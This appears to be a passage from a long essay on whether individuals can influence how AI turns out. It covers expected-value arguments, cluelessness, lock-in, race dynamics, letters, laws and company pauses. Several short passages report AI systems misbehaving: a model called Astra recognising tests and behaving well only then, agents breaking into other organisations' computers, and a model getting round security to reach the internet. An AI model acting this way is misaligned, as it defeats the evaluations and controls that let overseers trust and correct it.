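*Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* was also going to include a high estimate, in which everyone lives for 10^100 years and the population keeps growing by 2% a year. The author dropped it because the calculator couldn't handle the number.

A less extreme assumption leads to the same problem. If 10^36 people could one day live in our galaxy, an action with a 1 in 10^20 chance of preventing extinction would save 10^16 lives on average, and so would be worth more than saving everyone alive today.

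Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that we should give up any guaranteed benefit, however large, for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. Someone who followed such a theory might hand his wallet to any stranger who promised a large enough reward, because he couldn't be certain the stranger was lying. This is why many people reject views that set no upper limit on the value of the future.

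The case for working on AI need not be fanatical. A one-in-a-million chance is larger than the average American's chance of deciding the 2008 election, and few people consider voting fanatical. The calculation that gave 8,000 lives, and later 24, also counted only people alive today.

Ignoring every chance of one in a million or less wouldn't help either. If all 20,000 workers followed that rule, they would stay at home and the 2 percentage points would be lost. Parfit's engineers would make the same mistake if they ignored each component because its own chance of failing was so small. The relevant chance is the group's 2%, which isn't tiny.

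This defence fails if the group's chance is tiny too. If the entire field had a 1 in 10^15 chance of making a difference, only the vast number of future lives could make the work look worthwhile.

Even when the chance isn't tiny, a very high estimate is often partly a mistake. Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should adjust rough estimates towards what they would have expected beforehand. Suppose one kind of project saves 10 lives on average, and the errors in estimates of these projects' results have 99 times the variance of the true results. If both follow bell curves, someone who estimates that a project will save 8,000 lives should expect it to save about 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 8,000, or 90. This is a reason to distrust very high estimates without ignoring small chances altogether.

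### Do people owe a fair share anyway?

All these calculations assume that a person's reason to act depends on the good she can expect to do. Many people don't think about their duties that way. Klosko, a political philosopher, describes a taxpayer called Greene who owes a few thousand dollars to a government that spends more than a trillion. Most people would say Greene should pay, even though the money would make no noticeable difference to the government and his family could use it.

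The usual explanation is fairness. Greene benefits from roads and courts that other people pay for, so he should help pay for them. Nearly everyone would also benefit from a good AI outcome, and someone who hopes for one but leaves all the work to others seems to be acting as Greene would if he kept his money. This argument doesn't require estimating a probability.

Nefsky objects that such explanations don't work if the contribution is useless. In the desert example, if a pint does nothing for the thirsty men, it is hard to see why fairness would require a whole pint rather than a drop or a banner with a kind message. She thinks fairness can strengthen a person's reason to act, but only once we have shown that the action could help.

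Her objection is convincing for the quarter in the vending machine but weaker against work on AI, which might well help. For AI, the fairness argument has a different weakness, because nobody has worked out what each person owes. Greene can look up his tax bill, but a nurse with two children has no such figure for AI. She presumably owes much less than the head of an AI company, who helps to create the risk and profits from it. Fairness may require her to do something, such as supporting sensible laws, but it doesn't settle whether she should change careers.

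Another moral reason applies to people whose work might cause harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who could take a job in chemical weapons research. If he refuses, a less scrupulous chemist will take it, so the research will do at least as much harm. Many people still think he has a strong reason to refuse. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem, because it concerns whether someone should take part in harm that will happen anyway.

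An engineer with a job offer from an AI company she considers reckless could be in George's position. If the company would hire someone else, her refusal might not make AI any safer. She could still refuse because she doesn't want to help build something she believes may kill people.

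## Whether effects can be foreseen and whether they last

An engineer who refuses to help build a dangerous AI system at least knows what she is refusing. If she tries to make AI safer instead, she may be wrong about whether she is helping. Even if she does help, later events may cancel the effect.

### How worry about AI helped to start a race

The founding of the leading AI companies is the best-known attempt to help that may have backfired. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and said a year later that AI was the risk that worried him most this century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to emails that came out in Elon Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI with several others that December. Open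 Philanthropy, which feared an AI catastrophe, gave it $30 million in 2017. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic.

Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for roughly two decades, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

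All of this is well documented, but people disagree about how much difference it made. Competition intensified after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". However, Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, and Google already had a similar chatbot that it hadn't released, so OpenAI may have brought the race forward by only a year or two.

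People also disagree about whether starting the AI race earlier made things worse. Altman argued in 2023 that starting early is safer, because AI then improves gradually instead of leaping ahead once someone uses a large stock of spare chips. Anthropic says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused companies should be among the leaders. Both arguments serve the interests of the people who make them, but they could still be right.

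Even the safety research had mixed effects. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems using people's judgements of how the systems behaved. Several of the researchers saw it as a step towards alignment. The method also helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell.

### Effects that nobody could predict

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that ignorance of this kind affects every choice. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and some 2,000 years later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Almost any act changes when people meet and have children, so it changes who is born, and those people affect who is born after them. The foreseeable effects are a tiny part of the total. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, because nobody could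 ever tell which act that was.

Suppose one of OpenAI's founders had left a planning dinner five minutes early in 2015. He would have delayed different cars on the way home, and after a few generations the world might contain many people who would not otherwise have existed, one of whom could be a tyrant.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), calls this kind of ignorance simple and thinks it is harmless. The founder has no reason to think that leaving early is more likely to produce a tyrant than staying, so he can treat the two possibilities as equally likely. They then cancel out in expectation, and he can decide based on whether he is tired.

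Founding the company is a case of what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. The founder has specific reasons to expect both good effects, such as more safety research, and bad ones, such as a faster AI race. These reasons don't mirror each other, so he can't assume they cancel out, and he may have no idea how to weigh them.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that this distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. If so, even the decision to leave the dinner early is hard to evaluate. The decision to found an AI company is hard to evaluate whether or not the paper is right.

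### When reasonable estimates disagree

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) combines this problem with a cautious decision rule called maximality. When the evidence allows more than one set of probabilities, a person should consider them all. Maximality requires her to prefer one act to another only if that act has the higher expected value under every set.

For example, suppose the evidence in 2015 was consistent with two estimates of how much a new AI company would change the chance of a good AI outcome, in percentage points.

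| Estimate | Gain from safety work | Loss from a faster race | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Worried | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Founding the company is better on one estimate and worse on the other, so the rule allows the founders to go ahead or not. They could instead average the two estimates, but the answer would depend on the weights, which the evidence doesn't provide. With equal weights the average is −0.5, and with 70% of the weight on the hopeful estimate it is +0.5.

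A small improvement doesn't settle the matter either. If the founders promised to pay for bed nets that would save 1,000 people from malaria, the plan would clearly be better than before. But each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million lives, so the plan would still be better on one estimate and worse on the other.

Mogensen thinks the same reasoning undermines many of the rankings effective altruists have proposed. For instance, donating to bed nets saves more lives than granting wishes to sick children, but it might also affect population growth, politics and technology for centuries. If those effects are large enough and nobody can weigh them, the maximality rule doesn't require a donor to choose bed nets.

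### Effects that nobody has thought of

The founders in 2015 could at least have discussed a race. They were much less likely to foresee that a method for aligning AI would help turn chatbots into a mass-market product. DiGiovanni calls this problem unawareness in *Cluelessness* (2026). People overlook some possible outcomes entirely and describe others, such as "AI takes over", too vaguely to judge how good or bad they would be.

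His argument has three premises:

- To prefer one act to another because of its total consequences, a person needs grounds to expect that a perfectly informed and careful version of herself would give it the higher expected value.
- If her understanding of the consequences is too vague, she has no such grounds.
- Her understanding is that vague whenever she counts all the consequences, for everyone, for all time.

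DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring one act to another on those grounds. People can still have other reasons to be honest or compassionate. An electrician can also still trust her judgement about wiring, because he accepts such judgements when people understand how something works and have often been right about similar cases. Nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence or with civilisations spread across space.

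DiGiovanni argues that there's no reason to expect unknown good and bad effects to cancel out perfectly, the way they did when the founder left dinner early, because each newly discovered effect is evidence about what else people have missed. People who try to improve the far future have repeatedly found considerations that turned an apparently good plan into a bad one.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) replies that DiGiovanni confuses a difficult question with an unanswerable one. We are clueless in his sense only if nobody could reach a reasonable view about which act is better, however carefully they investigated. The essay compares the claim that we are clueless to doubting that the external world exists. It argues that it is more likely that one of the premises behind this claim is false than that we have no reason to expect a nuclear war to make the world worse.

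It also proposes value correlation, the principle that acts with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects too. Saving a child's life, for example, should usually help in the long run.

A commenter imagined someone who agreed with all the arguments but thought nuclear war might leave the survivors more peaceful, and asked why we should trust one guess over the other. The essay's author replied that no neutral procedure can settle such disagreements, in philosophy or anywhere else, so people have to look at the claims and judge them.

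The author is persuasive about nuclear war, but value correlation offers much less support for founding an AI company. Saving a child does immediate good, whereas the immediate effect of founding OpenAI was to add another organisation trying to build something its founders considered dangerous. The benefits depended on a longer and less certain chain of events.

In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, who included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, gave prizes to three but withheld an extra award of up to $50,000 because no essay had changed their minds much.

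The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that people can rule out some options even if they can't rank the rest. Suppose founding a company scores +2 on an optimistic estimate and −3 on a pessimistic one, while campaigning against such companies scores −3 and +2. A compromise scores −1 on both estimates. Tossing a coin between the first two options averages −0.5 on both, so nobody should choose the compromise. Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees, so that one extreme estimate can't prevent a judgement that all the others support.

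### How long a difference lasts

An effect can also be easy to foresee but not last. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* tests longtermism, the view that what people should do depends mainly on how it might affect the far future, by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on pandemics might prevent an existential catastrophe, but it is worth more than the health programmes only if the difference it makes lasts long enough.

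Two kinds of later event could end that difference. A civilisation that survives one danger may die of another, or a new civilisation may replace one that has died. After either event, it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate r per year from the year 3022 onwards. The chance that the difference lasts for another t years is then e^(−rt), and the research is worth

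p × the sum over all later years of [value in year t × e^(−rt)],

where p is how much the research raises the chance that civilisation survives until then.

Tarsney makes p very small to give longtermism a hard test. He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing but survival for the next 1,000 years, the chance of success would rise by only 1 percentage point. That effort would take about 10^16 hours of work. $1 million buys about 20,000 hours, or two trillionths of the total, so p is two trillionths of 1 percentage point, or 2 × 10^(−14).

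Thornley's *Summary* gives the values of r below which the research is worth more than the health programmes. The average time before an event cancels the difference is 1/r.

| Assumptions | r must be below | Average time before cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| People settle other star systems | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| People stay on Earth | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| People stay on Earth, with more generous assumptions | 0.006 | 170 years |

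Tarsney considers 0.000135 fairly high for r, so longtermism does well if people settle space. If they stay on Earth, longtermism probably fails under his cautious assumptions. The generous assumptions in the last row, which raise p to 1 in 10 billion and make the future civilisation 100 times as valuable as today's, together make the research 500,000 times as valuable. The result therefore depends heavily on guesses about how much $1 million can achieve.

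In one of Tarsney's examples, taking account of uncertainty about all these numbers makes the research over 100 billion times as valuable as the health programmes. But nearly all of that value comes from a scenario in which people build vast structures around stars to support enormous populations, and the probabilities in the example multiply to about one in a trillion. People who don't think such small probabilities should decide what they do will find the result much less convincing.

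Tarsney thinks ignorance limits people's influence more than weakness does. If an ordinary person knew the objective chance of every result of every act, she could write a book of instructions for world leaders, with enough new scientific discoveries and accurate predictions in it to persuade them to follow it.

The founding of OpenAI shows how an effect might fade. If OpenAI brought about advanced AI two years earlier than other companies would have, the difference might hardly matter by 2100. It would matter if something irreversible happened in the meantime, such as a catastrophe that two more years of safety research would have prevented.

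### Why constant danger makes safety work less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that reducing danger can be less valuable if the world is very dangerous, because a civilisation that survives this century may die in the next one. People who think the world is very dangerous often conclude instead that reducing the danger must be very valuable.

Suppose every century of civilisation is equally valuable and has the same risk r of extinction. If civilisation survives this century, it will last for 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. Reducing this century's risk by d therefore adds

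d × 1/r

centuries. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by 1 percentage point this century adds 0.05 centuries. If the risk is 2%, the same reduction adds 0.5. And since d can't be larger than r, even removing all of this century's risk adds only one century.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. A civilisation that survives this century lasts for 1,000 centuries on average, so reducing this century's risk by 1 percentage point adds an average of 10 centuries, 200 times as much as before. Thorstad thinks people need good evidence to expect such a sharp fall in risk and don't have it.

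Tarsney calls the idea plausible but speculative. Settling space would protect people from asteroids, but not necessarily from AI or engineered diseases. A hundred years ago, hardly anyone could have imagined the dangers that worry people most now, so new technology may create more.

This is a serious problem for anyone who justifies work on AI by its benefits to future generations, but a smaller one for people who want to protect those alive today, because the century the work might save is this one.

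### How AI could make effects permanent

Advanced AI might make the future much more stable. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares history to a ball that rolls over hills, changing direction many times before it settles in a valley. A small push can decide which valley the ball ends up in, but only if it comes before the ball settles.

Institutions change partly because people die and their successors want different things. AGI could remove this source of change. A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of robot soldiers and police, and store copies in several places. If later versions seemed to drift from their original goals, officials could restart the first version and ask it how to interpret the constitution. Two countries that trusted the technology could enforce a treaty in the same way.

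Rulers might also live indefinitely or upload their minds to computers. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s filling the government and the army with copies of himself. Governments and companies could design new beings, most of them digital, to approve of the existing order and never want to rebel, so there would be no need to watch them. People might edit their own minds so that they could never change their religion or politics.

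At the same time, there might be fewer shocks to upset these arrangements. Better forecasting would prevent many mistakes, and eventually there might be no major technologies left to invent. A single world power would have no foreign rivals. Even without one, if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first might keep them forever.

Nobody would need all these technologies at the start. Leaders who could hold on to power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

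He estimates that about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He also thinks preventing extinction changes the far future less than it seems to, because others might replace us. He thinks another species on Earth would have a more than 50% chance of rebuilding civilisation if humans went extinct. If none did, he thinks aliens would have about a 50% chance of settling this part of the universe. The chance that nobody replaces us could therefore be about 25%.

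Lock-in would answer part of Thorstad's argument, since very stable institutions could keep later risks low. It would also make the present more important. OpenAI's effect might fade if it only changed when powerful AI arrived, but if it changed which company or country was ahead when the world's institutions became fixed, the effect could last as long as those institutions.

However, lock-in would make mistakes last too. MacAskill says that an effect must predictably change the expected value of the future, and DiGiovanni would deny that anyone can make such predictions. MacAskill replies that people who want to prevent an AI takeover already judge that a civilisation run by AIs would be worse than one run by people. He sees no strong reason why they couldn't also judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. His reply shows that people who work against a takeover aren't clueless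 by their own standards, but their judgements could still be wrong.

The mechanisms also depend on people being able to align AGI reliably. If they can't, a government that tried to make its constitution permanent might lose control instead.

### Is this the most influential time in history?

In an earlier paper, "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", MacAskill was sceptical that the present is the most influential time ever. He meant, roughly, the time when a person could do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

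Suppose civilisation lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries. Without further information, the chance that this century is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. If the evidence about AI is 1,000 times as likely in the most influential century as in any other, the chance rises to only about 9%. People also often find reasons to think their own time is special.

He also pointed out that people's knowledge of how to do good has improved over time. Someone in 1600 who wanted to help the far future would probably have done better to leave the job to later people who knew more, and we may be in the same position. A dollar that grows by 5% a year becomes about $17,000 in 200 years, so it may be better to save money for wiser people to spend.

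Critics, including Toby Ord, replied that a person shouldn't start by assuming every century is equally likely to be the most influential. Extinction or lock-in could happen early, and after either, nobody could have much influence. The most influential century is therefore more likely to be an early one, and this century is early if civilisation has a million years ahead.

People can also have good reason to act now even if this isn't the most influential time. If a third of the variance disappears this century, two thirds will remain for later generations, but they won't be able to affect the third that has gone. Saving is also risky, because a future government that had locked in its power might confiscate the fund.

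### What each view advises

Consider a woman who has $10,000 to give away and would like to improve the chance of a good AI outcome.

If she accepts DiGiovanni's whole argument, she should choose on other grounds, such as loyalty, honesty or compassion. If she thinks she can set aside the effects she is clueless about, he suggests she should probably favour causes with near-term benefits, such as bed nets. If she prefers to rely on her best guess, she should look hard for ways each plan might backfire. He also mentions saving resources until the situation is clearer, which is close to MacAskill's older advice.

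Tarsney's results favour work on long-term survival for someone who expects people to settle space or is willing to bet on tiny chances. Thorstad's argument gives her a reason to prefer projects that would keep risk low for many centuries to projects that only help the world survive this century. If she agrees with MacAskill that lock-in could come soon, she might support efforts to prevent a seizure of power, or to keep options open, as he proposes with viatopia.

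Some acts look good on most of these views. The air filters that Buterin recommends against pandemics would also prevent ordinary infections now. They wouldn't give AI companies better models, and people could switch them off if they turned out to be a mistake. DiGiovanni would still say that nobody knows their total effect, but there would be good reasons to pay for them even without considering the far future.

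Starting an AI company that promises to be safer than its rivals is a much riskier choice than air filters. The company might do more for the long-term future than any number of filters, but it would immediately add a competitor, and its founders might be unable to undo the harm if they were wrong.

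## Who decides, and what individuals have changed so far

Hardly anyone can start a leading AI company, and many people conclude that the few who run one, along with two governments, will decide how AI turns out. There is a lot of evidence for this view, but in the past three years some people with no formal say have changed what AI companies and governments do.

### A handful of companies and two governments

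Training a leading AI system takes about 10% of the world's supply of the most advanced chips, according to a 2025 video by 80,000 Hours, so only a few companies can compete. Kokotajlo expects power to become even more concentrated. He says that if one to five companies each run millions of copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten artificial minds would "decide almost everything".

Anthropic staff already discuss some of the largest questions about AI's future, and nobody outside the company has a vote. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that some employees have come to expect that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei, the CEO, rejects the idea and disputes the reporting.

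The American government could overrule the companies, but President Trump has refused to slow AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. In September 2026 he vowed never to "stifle" AI. After the November elections he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

Companies that want to be careful also have to worry about their rivals. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model even though testers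 had told the company they couldn't say whether it was safe. Astra could tell that it was being tested in about half of the safety tests, so its good behaviour proved little.

### Why companies that want to slow down keep racing

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down. The scores show how well each company does by its own standards, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
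|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does. They therefore end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3. Promises don't help because each company gains by breaking its own, so only an enforced rule would get them to 3.

Now suppose both companies believe that racing is dangerous, so that racing ahead of a slower rival is worth 2 instead of 4. A should still race if B races, but if B slows, A now does better by slowing too. If q is the probability that B slows, slowing is worth 3q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should slow if q is above one half. In this version, a letter or an essay could change what the companies do just by making each more confident that the other will slow.

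OpenAI's rule and Anthropic's revised policy fit the second version better, since both make caution depend on what rivals do. But a company in the first version might write the same rules to look responsible. An enforced law would work in both cases, which is a reason to prefer laws to company promises.

### Technologies that people held back

Amodei calls stopping AI "infeasible and undesirable", and many people who dislike AI agree that it is infeasible. Karpf (2026) disagrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because new technologies develop in the direction that is profitable and regulation changes what is profitable.

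History partly supports Karpf's view. In a 2022 essay, Katja Grace of AI Impacts listed many technologies that people chose not to develop, or developed much more slowly than they could have. For example, American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines for about 30 years, although the bacterium was killing roughly half a million people a year.

Human cloning is the best-known example of restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep in 1996, and Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method in 2018, so a determined laboratory could probably have tried to clone a person. Dozens of countries banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Restraint has not been perfect in neighbouring fields. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. A court sentenced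 him to three years in prison, and no wave of imitators followed.

However, a cloned child would give no company a profitable product and no army an advantage, whereas AI already earns its makers tens of billions of dollars a year. People can also recognise a clone as different in kind, while a dangerous AI may be only a more capable version of a useful one. A laboratory that broke the ban on cloning would mainly harm one child, but a company that built a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone, so restraint on AI would have to be almost complete. Restraint on AI would be easier to check in one respect, because the largest data centres are hard to hide and a cloning laboratory fits into an ordinary building.

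Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison because they have enormous military value. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. Treaties, inspections and pressure from allies helped persuade many countries not to build a bomb. They did much less to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept adding warheads until the 1980s. This suggests that the countries leading in a technology may be able to keep it from spreading long before they agree to limit themselves.

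So people can sometimes stop a valuable technology. But one company or country probably can't stop AI alone, and stopping it together would probably be harder than banning cloning.

### Few people feel they have any control

The Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans how much control they have over whether AI is used in their lives. According to New Space Economy's (2025) summary, 57% said not too much or none at all, and 13% said a great deal or quite a bit. The share who wanted more control rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%.

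That question is about personal life, such as whether an employer uses AI to read a job application. Someone could have no say in that and still influence AI policy, or the reverse. Pew's later questions are closer to policy. The Next Web (2026) reports that in Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly.

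Confidence is low in Britain too. In the *UK AI Compass* survey, 80% of people said they didn't trust the government to manage AI, and only 10% expected the gains to reach ordinary people. "It's not for us," a former teacher from Lancashire said.

An Associated Press-NORC poll in October 2026 found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. One respondent, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch, expects self-driving trucks to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

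These polls show how people feel, which may not match how much they can do. If two thirds of a country want something but think pushing for it is pointless, politicians will hear from fewer of them.

### An employee who wouldn't sign

When people claim to have influenced AI, they may mean that many people paid attention, that a company or politician promised something, or that somebody behaved differently. Attention and promises can affect how AI turns out only if they lead somebody to behave differently. A person has influenced that behaviour only to the extent that it wouldn't have changed anyway.

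Kokotajlo helped change how OpenAI treated former employees. When he resigned in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although he expected this to cost him millions of dollars in shares. That May, the news site Vox published details of the company's exit agreements. Within a week, Altman had apologised and said OpenAI would not take back anyone's vested shares, and the company had released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it.

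OpenAI therefore quickly changed what it did. Vox also had leaked documents and other sources, so the story might well have come out without Kokotajlo. But people who had signed couldn't easily complain, and he was one of the few who could say openly what refusing had cost. He probably made the change happen sooner and may have made it possible. It was also an easy change for OpenAI to make, because it let former staff speak freely but didn't slow down any training runs.

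*AI 2027*, the scenario he published with colleagues the following year, drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have now read it, including Vice President Vance. That is a very large audience for a forecast by a small non-profit. Yet Vance serves in an administration that opposes slowing AI, and it is hard to find a decision by any government or company that would clearly have been different without *AI 2027*. It may have prepared people to take the incidents of 2026 seriously. Without it, they would still have heard warnings from well-known scientists, but perhaps not such a vivid account of how things could go wrong.

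### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The statement later had 1,171 signatures. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. They said that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

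The employees had asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than slowing down itself, but news reports made the request sound bolder. A typical headline was ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the statement, though it didn't commit either company to anything.

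John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In the example of companies A and B, this common knowledge would raise q. An engineer who privately wanted to slow down could now see that over a thousand others, including people at rival companies, had similar worries.

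Six weeks later Amodei borrowed the employees' phrase for the title of his first essay on slowing down. The White House also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But OpenAI had announced a week before the letter that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the hotline resulted from a state visit by China's president. Both governments would have had reason to discuss AI without the letter, and a hotline falls well short of tools for slowing AI down. The letter probably made it easier for executives to talk about a slowdown in public, but its effect on governments is much less certain.

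### Amodei's September essay and the pledges after it

Amodei runs one of the companies that decide, so he is not an ordinary individual. His case still shows how much even someone in his position can influence the other companies.

After the September essay, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, and Musk also responded favourably. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators, and OpenAI had brought in what Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded" evaluators.

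On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also moved more than 100 employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The company would now wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on more capable ones. Smaller-scale research continued, making up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

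Six weeks is a short time, but American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimates, then six weeks now brings about as much progress as three months did then. The 14-day wait is weaker. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and his own company waits at most a quarter of that.

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. A share price can jump for many reasons, especially less than two weeks after a company's stock market debut. But the rise is some evidence that a leading company can slow down for a few weeks without a heavy penalty, though it is little evidence about a two-year pause.

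It is harder to know what would have happened without the essay. AI systems from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers, in incidents that KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists from July onwards. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September only after one of them got round its security to reach the internet, and it would probably have done so even if Amodei had written nothing. The decision to match his offer on evaluators is easier to attribute to the essay, because Altman responded to that particular proposal within days. The incidents explain much of why the companies adopted safeguards at all, and the essay seems to have influenced which ones they adopted and when.

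Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed new rules for it, and he asks why the industry should be trusted to police itself. Zvi Mowshowitz worries about Anthropic's strategy of racing to the front to set a good example, which he says pushes rivals to adopt better practices but also to race harder. Progressive members of Congress want more than voluntary delays. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," wrote Representative Greg Casar in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence.

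### A California law and the people behind it

Some laws already exist, mostly at the state level. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers.

The law followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in 2024. Three small advocacy groups sponsored that bill, including Encode, which Sneha Revanur had founded in 2020 when she was 15. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it. He then asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Wiener used their advice in a milder bill, which Encode again co-sponsored. Anthropic endorsed it,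 and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

If Wiener had given up after the veto, some other legislator might have tried. The big companies had already promised to publish safety plans, and European rules were pushing them to do so. So California mostly turned an existing practice into a duty, and added the incident reports and the protection for employees. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law didn't prevent this because it lets companies rewrite their own plans as long as they publish and explain the changes.

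The effects spread to New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul signed a similar law in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. This is probably the clearest case so far of people outside the AI companies changing what the companies must do. The California law took two years and a second attempt by the same senator, and the state's governor made the final decision both times.

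### What voters changed in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterm elections. In an NBC News exit poll, 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) interprets the result as support for safeguards, though as a Democratic congresswoman she has a political interest in that interpretation. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and people who voted against a noisy data centre may have no opinion about superintelligence.

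Whatever caused the result, it matters for AI because, from January 2027, Democrats will run the committees that can summon executives and demand documents. Leading House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts many hearings and few new laws, because Trump can veto bills, most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats disagree about what they want. So far, voters have changed who can question AI companies but haven't yet changed what those companies are required to do.

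### Petrov, and the people nobody remembers

People often cite Stanislav Petrov to show that one person can matter. On 26 September 1983 he was the officer on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't fully trust the new system, so he told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right; the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

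It is less clear that he prevented a nuclear war. If he had reported an attack, senior officers would still have had to believe it, and they might have waited for ground radar, which showed nothing. If there was only a 5% chance that they would have launched, his decision would still be one of the most valuable anyone has ever made, but the world would probably have survived without it.

Petrov had his opportunity because he happened to be on duty that night. Someone testing an AI model might one day be in a similar position, with a strange result and a manager who wants to release the model tomorrow. Few people will face such a moment, and nobody can plan their life around it.

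Famous cases also make success look more common than it is. Suppose 200 people take a stand and four of them change something. If the public remembers all four and only two of the others, it will look as though two thirds of such people succeed, when the real figure is 2%.

AI also has half-forgotten failures, which should count in any judgment of what letters can do. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, many times more than signed the employees' letter, but no leading company paused. Musk signed it and launched a new AI company the same year.

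### What people in different positions can do

| Position | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
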